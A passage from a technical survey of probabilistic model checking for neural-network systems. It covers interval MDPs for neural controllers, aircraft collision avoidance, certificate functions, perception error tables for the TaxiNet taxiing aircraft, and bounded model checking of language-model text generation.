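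The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In the first task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car must not hit the one in front, which drives at a constant speed. The third is a pendulum with three actions. The table shows some of the results, where "spread" is the largest variation in an action's probability that the program allowed within a cell. "Merging" means that the program replaced new cells with older ones that fully contained them:

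| Task | Steps | Cells | Spread | Merging | States | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
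| Car | 7 | custom template | 0.33 | yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Car | 7 | custom template | 0.33 | no | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The program proved that the ball's controller never fails within 20 steps, although another setting had given an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. For the car, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62. All of these bounds are valid, so the lowest is the most useful, but an engineer who had tried only the fastest setting might have rejected a good controller. The custom template saved many cells in the earlier example but did worse than octagons here. Bacci and Parker suspect that its large cells eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

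Most of the step counts in the table are the largest the program could handle within three hours. It spent most of that time building the interval MDP rather than solving it.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, analysed a longer and more realistic task. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) Their networks tell an aircraft whether to climb or descend to avoid another one. Katz and colleagues examined how likely a collision is if the aircraft keeps following the advice, whereas the older ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice.

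The state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and the previous advice. There are nine possible pieces of advice, with a separate network for each possible previous advice. Each network has four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The property is that the aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

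The analysis begins with one large cell. The neural network verifier ReluVal determines which advice is possible in each cell, and the program splits any cell with more than one possibility until the cells reach a minimum size. To save time, the program first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If the corners get different advice, it splits the cell without calling the verifier. Splitting the cells this way took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

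The program then computes collision probabilities with the same worst-case formula as in the drone example. If a cell's possible successors have very different collision probabilities, it splits the cell again. Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a simpler problem in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second:

| Method | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
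| Splitting by advice only | 340,000 | 3 min | 1 |
| Also splitting if successors differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 min | 0.372 |
| Also splitting if successors differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| As above, plus more splitting by advice | 12 million | 106 min | 0.0268 |

The bound was not useful, even though the network's advice was known almost everywhere. The larger error came from uncertainty about which cell the aircraft would enter next, so a better neural network verifier would have made little difference.

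Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. For any encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally, the collision probability is at most 0.0605. The worst case occurs when both aircraft are descending quickly and the other one is about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Running the program also revealed an error in how the researchers had generated the networks. The program repeats its calculation until the values settle, so it could in principle stop too early, although an encounter lasts only 40 steps.

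The 6% collision probability is an upper bound for the worst starting state in a deliberately pessimistic model, where the aircraft responds to each piece of advice one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Simulations showed a similar pattern with somewhat lower probabilities. The bound shows that a guarantee over 40 steps is possible for a small network with four inputs, but it does not show that the system is safe enough to use.

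An analysis without probabilities would be less informative here. It would have to allow every possible sequence of accelerations, including very unlikely ones that lead to a collision, so it would classify the system as unsafe.

### Networks that predict the next state

All these methods need equations for the environment. If the equations are unknown, engineers can train a network to predict the next state from the current one. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) turn such networks into interval MDPs, assuming that the next state is the network's prediction plus normally distributed noise.

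For each cell, the program uses linear bounds on the network to compute a box that contains every possible prediction. It then bounds the probability of landing in each target cell, which is highest when the prediction is closest to the target's centre and lowest when it is farthest away.

Suppose the state is a single number, the predictions for a cell lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of reaching the target cell, which spans 0 to 1, is highest (0.68) when the prediction is 0.5 and lowest (0.16) when it is −0.5. The interval MDP therefore contains a transition with probability between 0.16 and 0.68. With several variables, the program changes the coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction, then multiplies the probabilities.

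Adams and colleagues use the interval MDP to choose between several existing controllers at each step, so that the system is as likely as possible to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The program computes both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success, and splits the cells that contribute most to the gap between them. These are the results on a laptop:

| System | Dimensions | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells | Time |
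|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 s |
| Car overtaking an obstacle | 3 | 4 × 50 | 10,000 | 36 min |
| Larger test system | 5 | 5 × 100 | 15,000 | 2 h |

For the five-dimensional system, a uniform grid of about the same size would have only seven cells per axis. The program still proved that success was almost certain from many starting states and almost impossible from many others. But these results hold for the trained model, and apply to the physical system only if the network's predictions and the assumed noise are accurate.

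### The cost of each extra dimension

With 50 cells per axis, a uniform grid has 2,500 cells in two dimensions, 6.25 million in four and about 15.6 billion in six. Storing one 8-byte number per cell in six dimensions would take 125 gigabytes, and storing the transitions would take far more. Splitting cells only where necessary reduced the count in the simpler aircraft problem to 12 million, about 5% of the 236 million in a uniform grid at the finest resolution. But in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and colleagues rule out their method for controllers that take images as input. A larger network mainly increases the time needed per cell.

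*Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) introduces factored interval MDPs, which describe transitions with fewer intervals by storing separate intervals for each variable. With four variables and 50 cells per axis, a cell can have 6.25 million successors, but a factored model needs only 4·50 = 200 intervals to describe them. The bounds are also tighter, because the worst case excludes combinations of probabilities that independent variables could not produce. Factoring does not reduce the number of cells, however.

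Mathiesen also speeds up the search for the worst-case probabilities by running it on graphics processors. The search sorts the successors by danger and then adds up probabilities in that order, and a graphics processor can do both steps in parallel. Mathiesen's analysis ignores rounding errors.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) aims for tighter bounds by adding intervals for groups of cells. In the one-dimensional example, the cells from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 each have a probability between 0.16 and 0.68. With only these two intervals, the probability of landing in one of the two cells could be as low as 0.31. But if the prediction moves away from one cell, it moves towards the other, so the true minimum for the pair is 0.84. An extra interval for the pair would stop the model checker from using probabilities at which the system usually misses both cells.

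Other researchers build interval MDPs directly from measurements. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to do this for a system whose equations are unknown, if there is a known limit on how quickly its behaviour changes from one state to the next. The method must allow for every behaviour within that limit, including transitions absent from the data, so some intervals start at zero. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) is more recent work on abstractions from data.

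### Certificate functions

A different approach avoids building an MDP. It looks for a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its current value.

The third condition makes B a supermartingale. Together, the conditions imply that the probability q of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state s is at most B(s). To see why, suppose the run stops when it reaches an unsafe state. B is then at least 1 with probability q and never negative otherwise, so its average is at least q. Because B is a supermartingale, that average can't rise above B(s).

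Suppose a second drone rises by 1 m with probability 0.6 and sinks by 1 m with probability 0.4 in each step, and crashes at a height of 0 or below. Let B(h) = (2/3)ʰ, where h is the height. The expected value after one step is

0.6·(2/3)ʰ⁺¹ + 0.4·(2/3)ʰ⁻¹ = 0.4·(2/3)ʰ + 0.6·(2/3)ʰ = B(h),

so the third condition holds. From a height of 10 m, the probability of ever crashing is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. This short calculation covers infinitely many heights and has no time limit, whereas MOSAIC needed tens of thousands of states for seven steps.

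Finding such a function for a neural controller is much harder. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a second network as B. Their tool, UniQQ, then checks the conditions, adds any counterexamples to the training data and retrains the network. They criticise MOSAIC for taking up to 50 minutes to analyse seven steps.

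Some systems are certain to fail eventually, so no useful bound on the probability of failure exists for unlimited time. Zhi and colleagues therefore also allow the expected value of B to rise by up to a constant c per step. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most B(s) + cT. If B(s) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, for example, the bound for 50 steps is 0.06.

The approach does not avoid grids entirely, because UniQQ checks the third condition on a grid of points. To cover the states in between, it requires the expected value of B to fall by at least a margin ζ at every safe grid point:

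ζ = τ · L_B · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π))

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The other three constants limit how quickly B, the environment and the controller can change with their inputs. If all three constants are 2, then ζ = 14τ. If B falls by only 0.01 per step, τ can be at most about 0.0007, so covering a unit square takes about two million grid points.

Taken literally, this test must fail at a grid point near the minimum of B, because the expected value of B can't fall below that minimum. A tool could avoid the problem by using separate constants for each region, since B can be flat around its minimum and the test would then need no margin there.

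Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four control tasks, including the pendulum and the cart, with random errors in the sensor readings. No failures occurred in simulations of the systems that UniQQ certified as completely safe. Comparing the certificates with simulations during training improved the bounds by up to 47.5%. The reported safety probabilities are averages over 10,000 random starting states, so unlike the results of the aircraft study, they don't bound the risk from the worst starting state.

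Mathiesen also develops certificate functions, including some that are constant within each cell. Linear programming can find these piecewise constant functions, and they approach the best possible certificate as the cells shrink. Mathiesen tested them on systems with up to eight dimensions, including models of quadcopters, and showed that they are closely related to interval MDPs. They don't require a neural network to represent B, but they again require dividing the state space into cells, whose number grows with each added dimension.

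## A camera-guided aircraft modelled from test data

The aircraft networks in the last section receive altitudes and speeds as numbers, so a neural network verifier can bound their advice over a whole cell of states. TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, instead receives a colour photograph of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

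To bound TaxiNet's output over a cell, a verifier would need a description of every image the camera could take from positions in that cell, and nobody has such a description. The same position looks different at noon, at dusk and in rain, and a scratch on the lens changes every image. A box around all these images would have 216,000 dimensions, one for each colour value, and would contain so many meaningless pictures that the bounds would be useless.

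One way around this is to train a second network to generate images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this for aircraft taxiing and emergency braking, and compares the generated images with real ones held back from training. Any proof then covers the generator's images, not the camera's. Another way is to analyse the controller and the aircraft's movement without the network and work out what requirements the network must meet, as in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). But Watson, Alur and colleagues point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that if the network does not meet such a requirement, the analysis does not measure how unsafe the system is.

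*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network in the model with a table of how often the network misreads each position.

### From an error table to a Markov chain

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions into a few classes and collect labelled images of each.
2. Run the network on the images and count how often it reads each true position as each estimated one.
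3. Divide each count by the total for its true position, and use the result as a probability.
4. Combine these probabilities with a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement, and check the resulting Markov chain in PRISM.

Suppose an aircraft can be left of the centre line, on it or right of it, and engineers test an invented network on 100 images from each position:

| True position | Read as left | Read as centre | Read as right |
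|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Centre | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Right | 2 | 18 | 80 |

The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the network outputs "left", and one position to the left if it outputs "right". An aircraft on the left therefore returns to the centre with probability 0.8, stays where it is with probability 0.18, and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.02. The right side works the same way.

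Let cₖ be the probability of leaving the taxiway within k steps from the centre, and sₖ the same probability from either side. Both are 0 for k = 0, and

cₖ = 0.9·cₖ₋₁ + 0.1·sₖ₋₁
sₖ = 0.02 + 0.8·cₖ₋₁ + 0.18·sₖ₋₁

From the centre, the probability is 0.002 for two steps, about 0.004 for three, about 0.19 for 100, and 1 with no limit on steps.

As with COOL-MC, a larger network does not make the chain any larger.

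### The TaxiNet study

TaxiNet has 24 layers, five of them convolutional. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled test images, on which the network's estimates were wrong by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway, which extends 8 metres to each side of the centre line, into five bands. They divided headings of up to 35 degrees either way into three. The network chose the right band for 62% of the positions and 70% of the headings. This is the table for headings:

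| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network is clearly biased towards "left", possibly because of where the camera is mounted. For positions, it confused the two sides of the centre line on only 8 of 7,024 images.

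The first property is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, and the second is that it never turns more than 35 degrees from the centre line. The researchers expressed the probability of violating each property in PCTL as P=? [F cte = −1] and P=? [F he = −1], where cte is the position, he is the heading and −1 marks an error. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the model stops after a chosen number of steps.

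Păsăreanu and colleagues published their PRISM code. Its transition probabilities imply that, within three control steps, the aircraft has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far. Within 29 steps, the chances rise to about 21% and 25%. A run ends at its first failure, so the two chances can be added, and nearly half of all runs fail within 29 steps.

The real aircraft would probably perform better than the model, which can exaggerate small errors. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres from the centre line and the network estimates 1.7 metres, the estimate falls into the wrong band, and the modelled controller may steer as if the aircraft were several metres off. The model also lets the aircraft cross a whole band in one step. The results are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting performance. Most of the excessive turns in the model occur when the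 aircraft points right, the network classifies it as pointing left, and the controller steers it further right. More training images of aircraft pointing right might therefore help.

PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a run of this length. Its calculation treats the table as exact, although the table comes from a sample. For example, only 398 images show the aircraft in the leftmost band, and the network read 101 of them correctly. The network's true accuracy for this band could easily be anywhere from 21% to 30%.

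To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute a confidence interval for the final probability from the counts. FACT produced intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% for three control steps, but could not finish longer runs within two hours. To save time, the researchers left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. By the sampling bound for rare failures, zero cases in 2,101 images still allow a true rate of up to about 0.14%. Including these transitions hardly changed the interval in a shorter test that FACT could finish.

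The 21% is therefore an estimate that depends on the test data, not a proof about the network. PRISM never analyses TaxiNet's weights, and an image unlike those in the test set could produce any output. The estimate also assumes that the network's errors in successive images are independent given the position, and that the test images represent those the aircraft will encounter.

### Run-time checks

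Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested whether the system could recognise images that TaxiNet was likely to misread. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they searched for patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. At run time, the system discards any image that produces one of these patterns and takes another. After ten discarded images in a row, it enters a safe mode.

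Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed the check. Among these, the network chose the right band for 66% of positions and 76% of headings. This small improvement has a large effect over many steps. The probability of leaving the taxiway within 29 steps falls from 21% to about 14%, and of turning too far from 25% to about 13%. The confidence intervals for three steps are also narrower.

The model probably understates how often the check would stop the aircraft. It treats failures as independent, so if an image fails with probability 0.179, ten in a row fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the camera takes these ten images from nearly the same place within a short time, so if low sun spoils the first, it will probably spoil the second. In the worst case, where whatever spoils the first image always spoils all ten, the aircraft would stop about 18% of the time.

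*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that makes a separate error table for each result of such a check and lets the controller respond to the result instead of discarding the input. In the main example, a robot travels between waypoints, and a network predicts whether it is about to collide with another moving object. The check tests whether the network's confidence is at least 80%.

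When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right in 95% of the cases that passed the check and only 50% of those that failed. When it was on a collision course, the figures were 93% and 89%. A controller can therefore trust an "all clear" or a warning that passes the check, but a warning that fails it is often a false alarm.

The controller has four settings, each the probability of waiting for one combination of prediction and check result. DeepDECS tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each setting, giving 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers, and uses PRISM to compute each controller's collision risk and journey time. It rejects any controller whose probability of avoiding a collision is below 0.9 and, of the rest, keeps those with the best trade-offs between safety and speed. Adding a second check, for local robustness, improved the trade-offs further. Controllers designed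 as if the network were always right did not perform as predicted.

This is a good use of a probabilistic model checker because engineers can compare thousands of controllers without collecting new test data. But the comparison still relies on both assumptions. The model draws a new error at random each time the robot waits and looks again, and Calinescu and colleagues state that the test data must represent what the system will meet in operation.

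### Errors that last

The independence assumption can make a probability either too low or too high. In the three-position example, suppose that in 2% of runs glare makes the network output "right" in every position, and in another 2% glare makes it output "left" in every position. With suitable errors in the other 96%, the error table is the same as before, but the network now mistakes one side for the other only in glare.

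An aircraft that starts in the centre in either kind of glare leaves the taxiway after two steps, and in all other runs it never leaves. The probability of leaving is therefore 4% over any number of steps from two upwards:

| Steps | Independent errors | Lasting glare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 19% | 4% |

The independent model gives a twentieth of the true risk for two steps and nearly five times the true risk for 100 steps. A larger set of test images would not reveal the difference, because the table does not record the order of the errors.

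Evidence from other systems suggests that errors persist. *ERA* (2026) studies a robot that searches for objects and estimates distances from camera images. It reports a correlation of 0.87 between the errors of two views taken less than half a metre apart. Averaging the two views removed only 3% of the error, but would have removed 29% if the errors had been independent. *The missing link* (2021), which concerns safety arguments for automated driving, describes how rain could make a car misplace an oncoming vehicle in several images in a row. The car would then misjudge the vehicle's speed and might turn left in front of it.

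The usual reply is to include the lasting cause in the model. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet by dividing the test images into bright and dark ones and making an error table for each. TaxiNet chose the right heading band for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers then computed the probability of a failure of either kind over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that is at least 90% likely to start on the centre line and point straight ahead:

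| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for each step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all images. It overstates the risk on a bright day tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half, but is about right on average. The accuracy figures imply that roughly 43% of the images are bright, so if the lighting stayed constant within each run, the average failure probability would be about 33%.

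The figure in the last row is also lower than the original model's failure rate, which is nearly one half after only 29 steps. One likely reason is that Watson and colleagues counted errors in position and heading together, while Păsăreanu and colleagues used separate tables and treated the two as independent. If so, assuming independence affects the average more than the simplification about lighting does.

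Watson and colleagues bound the probability of failure when the order of bright and dark periods is unknown. From a suitable starting position, the probability over k periods in any order is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ, which is 52% for two periods and 84% for five. They advise taking such high figures "with a grain of salt" because the model is so coarse.

Separate tables help only with causes that somebody has identified and labelled. Within the dark period, the model still draws a new error at every step, although a reflection on wet ground could mislead the network for many steps in a row.

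### Images from somewhere else

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will meet, and that this distribution never changes. Confidence intervals do not account for errors in these assumptions. For example, a million images from a sunny airport would give a very narrow interval around the wrong value for a snowy airport.

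In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose testing the assumption with new data. They first build an interval MDP from the original images, replacing each probability with a confidence interval, and use a model checker to compute the worst-case risk. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to lie within the original intervals.

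Suppose the original interval for the probability of recognising the centre position is 0.85 to 0.95. If the network recognises 90 of 100 new images, there is a roughly 90% chance that the new probability lies within this interval, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. If it recognises only 70, the chance is almost zero, and the old result should not be used. In tests on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

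*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing environments by computing a new controller whenever the network and its error figures are updated. Both approaches need fresh data from the new conditions, so neither helps an aircraft that encounters snow for the first time while taxiing.

### Conservative perception models

Even with representative data, using an error table also means assuming that the network is equally reliable everywhere within a band, but a car's camera detects an obstacle more easily at 30 metres than at 35. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore widens the probabilities in two steps.

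First, they replace the detection rate in each band with a confidence interval. For the whole model to be right with 95% confidence, each interval needs a higher confidence, which with 40 bands would be 1 − 0.05/40, or 99.875%. Second, they fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the band. In one of their tests, the detection probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.50 at 35. An interval of 0.54 to 0.58 for this band would become about 0.42 to 0.70. The result is an interval MDP, which PRISM can check.

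Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11. They built the models from 181,000 images and estimated the true crash probability from 500 separate drives, 330 of which ended in a crash. A model that used plain detection rates, like the original TaxiNet model, never gave a range that contained the true probability, at any band width. Confidence intervals alone were enough only for narrow bands. The full method gave a range that contained the true probability at every width, although in a simpler test its ranges became very wide with wide bands.

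The guarantee holds only if the true detection probability varies within a band by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues found this largely true in their tests but left a theoretical analysis to future work. Independence is again a problem, because the formula for the confidence intervals counts every image as a separate trial, but the 181,000 images came from only 500 approaches to the same obstacle, or about 360 per approach. If errors persist during an approach, the intervals should be wider.

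Later work uses such models in shields, which are filters that run with the system and block any action the model does not show to be safe enough. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests a shield on a simulated taxiing task with 15 states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) represents the network's errors by intervals and proves a bound on safety over a fixed number of steps. The bound holds if the intervals computed from the data are correct, which has a stated probability, and it shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows.

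## Text generation by language models

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network therefore outputs transition probabilities directly, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues had to estimate theirs from test data because TaxiNet always gives the same output for the same image.

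Text generation by a language model is already a Markov chain. Each state is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Each step adds one token, with the probability the network assigns to it. The weights are fixed and the network takes the whole prefix as input, so the probabilities depend only on the current state.

Suppose a tiny model plans how to machine a metal part, using only the words "cut", "polish" and "stop":

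| Plan so far | cut | polish | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| cut | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| cut, polish | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| polish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, produces "cut, polish, stop". Sampling produces this plan with probability 0.9·0.7 = 0.63, "cut, stop" with probability 0.27, "polish, stop" with probability 0.08, and an empty plan with probability 0.02. If cutting must come before any polishing, P=? [F misordered] is 0.08 under sampling and 0 under greedy decoding.

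Most text generators also have a temperature setting, and each temperature gives a different Markov chain. The network computes a score for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy decoding.

Since a prefix can only grow, the chain has no loops. A model checker can compute every probability in one backward pass from the finished texts, so it avoids the problem of when to stop value iteration. The difficulty is the chain's size, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20.

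### LLMCHECKER

Nearly all of the token sequences a language model could generate are extremely unlikely. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) tested several language models on 153 prompts. For Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of more than 90% on average. Meta's Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total.

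The tool LLMCHECKER expands only the most likely tokens. At each prefix, it takes tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has taken k tokens. Each of these tokens leads to a new state, and the remaining probability goes to a leftover state where the run ends. Expansion stops when the generated text reaches a fixed number of tokens, and LLMCHECKER then passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm.

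PCTL cannot express what a text means, so the user supplies a function that converts each text into an integer. One such function is positive if the text contains mostly male terms and negative if it contains mostly female ones. Others measure sentiment, readability or similarity to a protected text.

Gross and colleagues used the first function on continuations of "The player won because". These results are for five new tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15:

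| Model | States | Time to build | Time in Storm | Male terms | Female terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 44 min | 1 min | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 51 min | 4 min | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 5.3 h | 3.9 h | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 6.4 h | 7.0 h | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |

Two other models, Gemma-7B and BERT, produced no useful text for this prompt. Storm's seven-hour running time is surprising because a backward pass over 255,085 states should take less than a second. Storm probably spent most of the time reading the model description, which lists the states one by one.

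Another prompt was "Lolita, light of my life,", the opening of Nabokov's novel. The probability of a continuation very similar to the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B. For "The exam was", the paper describes Llama 2's continuations as predominantly negative, but its own figures are 0.01 for clearly positive text and 0.003 for clearly negative text. Small changes to the prompt also affected the output, with male terms much more likely after "athlete" or "champ" than after "contestant" or "jock".

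### How much probability is lost

If the program keeps exactly a share α of the probability at each step, it keeps αⁿ after n steps:

| Kept per step | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The real loss can be smaller, because a single token may have a probability far above α, or larger, because k tokens may not be enough to reach α. Keeping more probability means keeping more tokens, which makes the tree grow quickly. With three tokens per step, there are 59,049 different texts after ten steps and about 5·10⁴⁷ after 100.

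For the gender queries, with α = 0.8 and five tokens, the leftover state could therefore hold around two thirds of the probability. Mistral's 0.0365 is a lower bound, and the true probability of male terms could be many times higher. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because a model that spreads its probability over more tokens loses more of it to the leftover state. Gross and colleagues do not report how much probability each chain lost.

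The problem is worst for a query about readability, which used α = 0.6, k = 3 and ten tokens. If each step kept exactly 0.6 of the probability, only 0.6% would remain after ten tokens. The computed probability that the text would remain readable throughout was 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0 for Llama 2. Runs that enter the leftover state apparently count as unreadable, so even a model that always wrote simple prose could have scored close to zero.

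Many text generators also discard unlikely tokens, using settings known as top-k and top-p, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If LLMCHECKER used the same settings and rescaled in the same way, its chain would describe such a generator exactly, and the lost probability would not matter. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but wanted to stay close to the model's own probabilities.

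### Bounds on the true probability

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use the lost probability to calculate how far a result can be from the truth. Their program expands the tree of prefixes with four rules:

1. Tokens with a probability below 0.5% get no state of their own, and their probability goes to a leftover state.
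2. A path whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000 also goes to the leftover state.
3. A path that breaks the grammar of the output goes to a state called "invalid".
4. A path that is still unfinished after 20 tokens goes to a state called "truncated".

Every other path ends in a completed text. Let φ be a property of completed texts, D the pruned chain and M the full model. Spieker and colleagues prove that

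P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(leftover) + P_D(truncated).

The lower bound holds because every path in the pruned chain is also a path of the full model, with the same probability. The upper bound assumes that every path that ends in a leftover or truncated state would have gone on to satisfy φ. Invalid paths don't count towards the upper bound, because a text that has broken the grammar stays invalid however it continues.

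In the machining example, suppose the program discards tokens below 10%. From the empty plan it keeps only "cut", and the combined probability of "polish" and "stop", 0.1, goes to the leftover state. Both remaining plans are in the right order, so the probability of a correctly ordered plan is between 0.9 and 1. The computed probability of a misordered plan is 0, but the true value is 0.08. The theorem still holds, since it only guarantees that the true value is between 0 and 0.1.

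The program can then refine the chain by expanding the most probable discarded tokens, ranked by the probability of reaching the prefix times the probability of the token. Here "polish" comes first with 0.08, ahead of "stop" with 0.02. Expanding "polish" reveals the plan "polish, stop", which narrows the bounds to 0.90–0.92 for ordered plans and 0.08–0.10 for misordered ones.

The program produces a counterexample by searching for the most likely path that violates the property. It gives each step a length of −log p, where p is the step's probability. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a standard shortest-path algorithm finds this path.

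### A manufacturing planner

Spieker and colleagues first tested the method on a real planning model, a small GPT-2 network with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Its input is six features of a part, such as shape and surface finish, and its output is a sequence of manufacturing operations. The model has eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible parts. The researchers built a chain for every test part of every version, 37,554 in all, and PRISM checked them all without failure.

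The table shows average results for six of the versions. The last column gives the share of parts for which a sampled plan provably has its operations in the right order with probability at least 0.9:

| Training data | Accuracy | States | Completed plans | Leftover | Parts with ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 25% |
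| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 58% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 97% |
| 50% | 100% | 16 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 100% |

Test accuracy here measures whether greedy decoding reproduces the reference plan exactly. Every version from 15% upwards scores 100%, but sampling departs from the retained plans about 9% of the time in the 15% version and 2.6% of the time in the 70% version.

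This difference does not show that the 15% version makes more mistakes. Even with much lower thresholds, some of the 70% version's probability remains outside its retained plans. Spieker and colleagues describe this remainder as spread over valid alternative plans, but the program never expanded those plans, so it did not check whether they are valid. A more thorough search seems feasible, since the vocabulary is so small that fewer than 1,000 single-token changes could lead away from an 18-token path.

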